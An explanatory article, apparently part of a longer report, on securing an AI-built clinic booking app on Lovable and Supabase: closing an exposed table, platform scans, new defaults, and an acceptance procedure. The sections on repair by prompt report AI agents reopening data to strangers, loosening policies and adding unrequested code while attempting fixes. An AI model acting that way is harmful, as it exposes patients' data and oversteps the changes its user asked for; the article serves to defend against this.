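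1. Close the bookings table. Writing good policies may take days, but one command closes the table and stops further copying.
2. Replace the secret keys that the exposure could have revealed. If the app stores keys in the open table, replacing them before closing it would expose the new ones too.
3. Save the logs. Supabase keeps them for only a day on its Free plan, and the tests in step 5 will add requests that look much like a thief's.
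4. Correct the grants and policies.
5. Test every operation as every kind of user.
6. Look for altered data, then reopen the app. Until the tests confirm that strangers can't write to the table, a row that was right in the morning may be wrong by the afternoon.
7. Tell the people affected.

A full notice depends on the earlier steps, but the GDPR's 72-hour deadline may require a first notice to the authority before the policies are fixed.

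Unpublishing the app does not close the table. It makes the app's web address inaccessible, Lovable explains, but the database has an address of its own. A stranger who has that address and the public key doesn't need the page. This command, which the physiotherapist can run in Supabase's SQL editor, closes the table itself:

```sql
revoke all on table public.bookings from anon, authenticated;
```

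Patients lose access as well, so the clinic must take bookings by phone for a while. The command also doesn't block any view or function that returns the same data with its creator's rights. If it isn't clear which routes are open, it is safer to switch off the project's whole Data API, which browsers use to reach the tables. Uploaded files and server functions have separate addresses and need closing separately.

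The clinic can keep its public key because it was never secret. Supabase allows more than one of its newer secret keys at a time, so the clinic can create a second one, move its server functions to it and then revoke the first. Supabase automatically revokes a newer secret key found in a public GitHub repository, but that does not help with a key in the clinic's web page.

The saved logs may have gaps. According to Supabase's *Changelog*, the database stopped logging each connection by default on 9 July 2026, both on new projects and on existing Free and Pro ones. If the clinic's database password leaked, there may be no record of who connected with it.

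For step 4, Supabase recommends turning on row-level security (RLS), revoking the existing grants, restoring only those each role needs, and writing a file of tests for the table. The RLS Tester, which Supabase added to its dashboard as a preview in April 2026, lets the owner run a query as any role and see which policies applied. It runs only read queries, so it would not show that Ana can mark her own booking as paid.

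A backup from before the exposure can help find altered rows, but restoring all of it would erase the real bookings made since. The backup may also be missing, since a timing fault could silently skip a day's backup for some Supabase projects until it was fixed in August 2026.

### How a repair by prompt can fail

The physiotherapist will probably ask the platform to make these repairs. Closing the table breaks the appointment list, so the next message is likely to be "patients can't see their bookings, please fix it". The quickest fix is to restore the grants and add a `using ( true )` policy, which reopens the table to strangers.

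Even a helpful error message can lead an AI agent to expose data. When a grant is missing, Supabase's error message includes the command to add it, so that an agent can correct its own mistake, according to Supabase's *Tables not exposed to Data and GraphQL API automatically* (2026). Suppose the appointment page fails to pass on Ana's sign-in token. The database then treats her as an anonymous visitor, and the error message suggests a grant for "anon". The right repair is to send the token. If RLS is off, the suggested grant opens the table to everyone. If the patient-only policy is in place, the grant exposes nothing, but Ana's list is still empty, and the agent may loosen the policy next.

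The same announcement includes instructions for owners whose apps break under Supabase's new defaults. The first step restores permission to read, add, change and delete rows in every table, for strangers as well as signed-in users. The owner is then supposed to revoke access to private tables one by one. An agent that ran the first step to repair a waiting list would also undo the command that closed the bookings.

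Programmers also struggle to repair apps by prompting. In *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) describe building a code-analysis tool whose results did not display correctly. Each time they asked for a fix, the AI assistant added hundreds of lines, including new endpoints and debugging panels, and the fault remained. When they read the code themselves, they found a simple mismatch between the browser side and the server side. In another of their projects, the assistant regenerated one service with a different login method, and the services that depended on it began to refuse requests. These are anecdotes from one team. The physiotherapist, who could not read code as they could, would have been left with the extra endpoints, each of which might respond to requests from strangers.

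A better request covers both what must work and what must stay forbidden: "Signed-in patients must see their own bookings. Other patients and signed-out visitors must still get none of them." The physiotherapist can then check both results, and the repair is finished only when Ana gets her two rows and the stranger gets none.

### What Lovable's checks look for

A platform can also look for faults before an app goes online. Lovable's first security scan came with Lovable 2.0 on 24 April 2025 and ran when builders published apps that used Supabase, according to TestingCatalog's *Lovable 2.0 introduces Chat Mode Agent alongside Multiplayer support* (2025). Palmer objected that the scan checked only whether a policy existed, so a table with the policy `using ( true )` would pass.

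That June, Lovable's *Secure Vibe Coding* (2025) described the scan as Supabase's Security Advisor, built into Lovable to run a set of fixed checks on a database's settings. It acknowledged that the scan sometimes missed incorrect database set-ups. By January 2026, Supabase said the Advisor also looked for policies that could be stricter. Either the Advisor had improved or Palmer's description was a little too narrow.

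To address the gap, Lovable added a second tool, an AI reviewer that reads the whole app and suggests fixes. Lovable also began blocking secret keys that builders tried to put into an app's code, about 1,200 a day by its own count. In August 2025 it released a further version, which *Lovable is where vibe coding meets security* (Andriushchenko, 2025) describes as a modular system to which Lovable could keep adding checks.

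Since 1 June 2026 a quick scan has run by itself whenever someone publishes. Lovable (2026) put its length at 10 to 15 seconds and said that it replaced a scan of several minutes. It does not analyse the app's code. The AI review is now a separate, optional step that usually takes 3 to 13 minutes, according to Lovable's *Security view*. Lovable's current documentation calls the two groups automatic and advanced checks, and both are free. For the faults in the clinic's app, they compare as follows:

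| Fault | Automatic checks | Advanced checks |
|---|---|---|
| The bookings table has no RLS | Cover it | Cover it |
| A policy lets everyone in | Cover it | Cover it |
| The page contains the secret key to the AI service | Do not cover it | Cover it |
| The chat function answers strangers | Do not cover it | Cover it |
| Patients can read notes that this clinic wants to keep private | Do not cover it | May find it, if something in the project shows that the notes are private |

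The table lists what Lovable says the checks look for, but not how often they find it. The second line meets Palmer's main objection, because the automatic checks now look for a rule that lets everyone in.

The last line is harder for any scanner to check, because what the clinic wants may not be in the code. Lovable's security memory lets builders give the scanner and the coding agent a description of their app, so the physiotherapist could enter the written list of who may do what. But the memory also records which warnings a builder dismisses, so that they appear less often. A builder who dismisses a real fault as intended may not be warned about it again. Lovable says that in its own tests the memory reduced ignored findings by about 20%. That could mean fewer false alarms, but it doesn't show that the scanner finds more real faults.

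Both groups of checks read code and settings without attacking the running app. For an attack test, Lovable offers a connection to Aikido, a security company that charges separately. Aikido's AI agents send real requests to the app and report only what they manage to exploit. This should produce fewer false alarms than a scan, but an agent that reads another user's booking still has to know whether bookings are meant to be private, as at a clinic, or visible to other members, as they might be at a tennis club.

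### Whether a warning stops publication

By default, even critical findings do not stop a user from publishing a Lovable app. The publish dialog shows the number of critical findings on one line. If the app uses Lovable's built-in backend, a second dialog lists up to three of them, with buttons to review them, try to fix them or publish anyway. The clinic has its own Supabase account, so the physiotherapist would see only the number.

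In Lovable, a workspace's owner or administrator can turn on a setting that blocks publication until someone resolves the critical findings. It is on by default only in new workspaces on the Enterprise plan, whose customers are the most likely to employ someone who understands the warnings. This default would do more good on the plans that people like the physiotherapist use. But a false alarm would then keep a harmless app offline, and its builder might learn to dismiss findings just to publish. Lovable already lets builders ignore a finding by choosing "This is intended" or "I accept this risk".

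A block at publication can also come too late. When a builder accepts a draft in Lovable, its changes to the database and server functions take effect in the live app immediately, while the pages change only when the builder publishes. If a draft that adds a waiting list creates a table without RLS, the table is open before the publish dialog has checked it. The physiotherapist should therefore run the checks straight after accepting a draft.

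Lovable can fix some findings automatically if the builder enables this. It then tries to fix up to three recent findings with each build request, but only critical database faults and vulnerable packages. Lovable advises builders to review every fix and test it thoroughly.

### Replit and Base44

Replit introduced a security scan on 16 May 2025, about three weeks after Lovable did (Replit, 2025). Replit's *Project Security Center* describes a lighter check that now also runs while the agent builds. It searches the files the agent has just changed for common insecure patterns and for secrets written into the code. This can catch a key on the day the agent writes it, but the check does not re-examine unchanged files for older faults, and its results do not appear as a separate report.

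Replit runs another scan before publication. A critical finding stops the app from going online only if the setting "Block publishing of critical vulnerabilities" is on. That setting is among the advanced publishing options, which people who have never heard of a critical vulnerability are unlikely to open.

Such scans all miss faults in the platform itself. Scanning a customer's app would not have revealed Base44's 2025 registration flaw, for example, because the flaw was in the platform's own endpoints. Base44 could have caught it by keeping an invitation-only test app and trying to register for it as an outsider after every update.

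### Supabase's new defaults

A safe default protects people who never run a scan. Supabase has changed two of them, one for RLS and one for grants.

By default, RLS is on only for tables made in the dashboard, not for those AI agents create through code. Supabase notes that some developers switch it off even in the dashboard while they try things out. In 2025 Supabase added a one-click option that switches on RLS for every new table, however it is created, but the owner has to know the option exists.

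The default for grants changed in stages:

- **28 April 2026:** owners could choose, when creating a project, that new tables would start without grants for the Data API.
- **30 May 2026:** this began to become the default for new projects, over a few weeks.
- **30 October 2026:** the date Supabase set for applying it to new tables in all existing projects.

For a bookings table, the settings work out like this:

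| How the table came about | RLS | Grants for strangers | What a stranger can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the dashboard, old grants | On | Yes | Nothing, until someone adds a policy |
| By an agent, old grants | Off, unless the agent switches it on | Yes | Everything |
| By an agent, new default | Off, unless the agent switches it on | None | Nothing, until the agent adds a grant |
| By an agent, new default and automatic RLS | On | None | Nothing, until someone adds a grant and a policy |

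The third line is an improvement because forgetting RLS no longer opens the table by itself. But the app needs grants to show any data, so the agent will add them. If it adds one for strangers and still forgets RLS, the table is as open as before. The fourth line is safer because exposing the bookings takes two mistakes.

None of this closes a table that is already open, because existing tables keep their grants. Supabase could remove those grants, but that would take a restaurant's public menu off its website as well as stop the clinic's leak, and Supabase can't tell from the settings which tables are meant to be public. Instead, it flags tables in the Security Advisor and emails the owners. On Lovable's built-in backend, those emails presumably go to Lovable, since Lovable is Supabase's customer there.

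An owner can easily be wrong about an old project's security. In *I scanned my own Supabase project and found 17 tables*, Perufitlife, a developer with two products on Supabase and more than a year's experience with it, describes assuming that RLS was on everywhere, so the change didn't matter. A short script then found 17 tables that anyone with the public key could read. A warning doesn't fix the table, though, as Supabase's *Advisors* points out.

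### Asking for security in the prompt

Builders can also ask for safer code when they describe the app. The best evidence is a 400-app experiment by Andročec, in which adding a paragraph of security requirements to the request reduced scanner findings by 35% across two coding agents, with a margin of error from 29% to 40%. The apps ranged from a page that greets visitors by name to systems with several roles and workflows. The requests were otherwise identical, nobody corrected the code afterwards, and the same scanners examined every app.

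The paragraph's requirements included strong password storage, protection against SQL injection, secure cookies and keeping secrets out of the code. The reductions were 37% and 41% in the two simpler groups of apps, and 30% and 26% in the two more complex ones. Andročec treats that difference as only suggestive, but the clinic's app, which has both patients and staff as users, resembles the more complex ones.

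The design can't show that the words about security caused the difference. The requests with the security paragraph were also longer and more prescriptive, and Andročec suggests repeating the test with an unrelated paragraph of the same length. Each agent also built each version only once, so chance affects any single pair of apps, though it matters less across 200 pairs.

A finding is only something a scanner reports. After Andročec merged duplicates, 7,553 findings remained, of which 832 were probably false alarms caused by the test set-up. Nobody checked whether an attacker could exploit any of the other 6,721. When Invicti's researcher checked a few dozen of the worst reports from another set of generated apps, only a handful were real.

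The number of findings also depends on the scanner. Waseem and colleagues ran an AI-based scanner on seven small apps of their own and got 970 findings, about 139 per app, of which 83% were high severity. Andročec's scanners reported about 17 per app, of which 10% were high severity. The apps differed too, but that probably doesn't explain all of the eightfold gap.

A 35% drop in findings may not reduce risk by the same amount. Suppose a scanner reports 20 problems in the clinic's app, most of them missing headers and weak cookie settings, and the paragraph cuts that to 13. If the open bookings table was not among the 20, the patients are hardly any safer. The apps in the experiment had their own servers, and the paragraph contains nothing about RLS, so we can infer little from the result about the fault that scans of Lovable apps find most often.

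The paragraph is still worth adding because it lengthened the median building time by less than three minutes, from 180 to 350 seconds with Claude Code and from 129 to 168 with Codex. It also led the agents to install more outside packages, and the number of security warnings varied greatly with the packages they chose. Of the apps written for Node.js, a common server technology, 67 used at least one password or data-storage package that needs a chain of other software to install. All 67 had high-severity warnings, 5.1 each on average. The 12 apps that used only simpler equivalents had none. Twelve is a small number, and Andročec noticed the pattern only afterwards. If it holds, the platforms should name the safer packages in their standing instructions, since the physiotherapist can't be expected to know them.

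### An acceptance procedure without reading code

A builder who can't read code can still refuse to accept an app until it has passed some tests. For the clinic, this takes perhaps an afternoon:

1. Write down who may see, add, change and delete each kind of information, including what patients must never be able to do. Give the platform this list with the first request, and ask for code that is ready for production.
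2. Fill a copy of the app with invented data for two patients and one member of staff.
3. Run every check the platform offers, including the optional ones. For each finding, ask the platform what a stranger could do with it. Switch on the setting that blocks publication.
4. Have the platform write tests that send requests straight to the database and the server functions as a stranger, as each patient and as staff. Compare the results with the list from step 1, not with what the platform says they should be.
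5. Include something that a stranger should be able to read, such as the opening hours. If the test returns nothing for those either, it is probably broken, and its zeros for the bookings prove nothing.
6. Check who can open the published app, and visit it from a private browser window.
7. Publish, then repeat the stranger's read requests on the live app. Repeat the whole procedure after any change that touches data, logins or payments.

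One failure in step 4 is enough to postpone the launch. After the repair, the builder should rerun all the tests, because a fix for one role can open the table to another, as it apparently did at Linkable.

The procedure would miss anything not on the list, so a physiotherapist who doesn't think of the `paid` column won't test it. It would also miss a function the platform omitted, a signing secret that strangers can guess, a flaw in the platform's own endpoints, and most faults that need an unusual sequence of requests. The agent that wrote the app also writes the tests, so the same oversight may appear in both. Having a different AI model write the tests would reduce that risk somewhat.

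Lovable advises builders to consider a professional security review for apps that handle sensitive data or do something critical. A more definite rule is to pay for a review before launch if a leak would do harm that the builder couldn't undo. This rule covers apps that hold health records, identity documents, information about children or private messages. It also covers apps that move money through their own code, or whose secret keys give access to other systems. A club's fixture list doesn't need a review. An app that holds only names and appointment times is harder to judge, but at a clinic even an appointment can reveal that someone is ill.

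The reviewer needs the written list, two patient accounts, and access to the code and the database settings. The agreement should include a second test after the repairs. If the clinic can't afford this, it can keep treatment notes out of the app and use it only for opening hours and callback requests.
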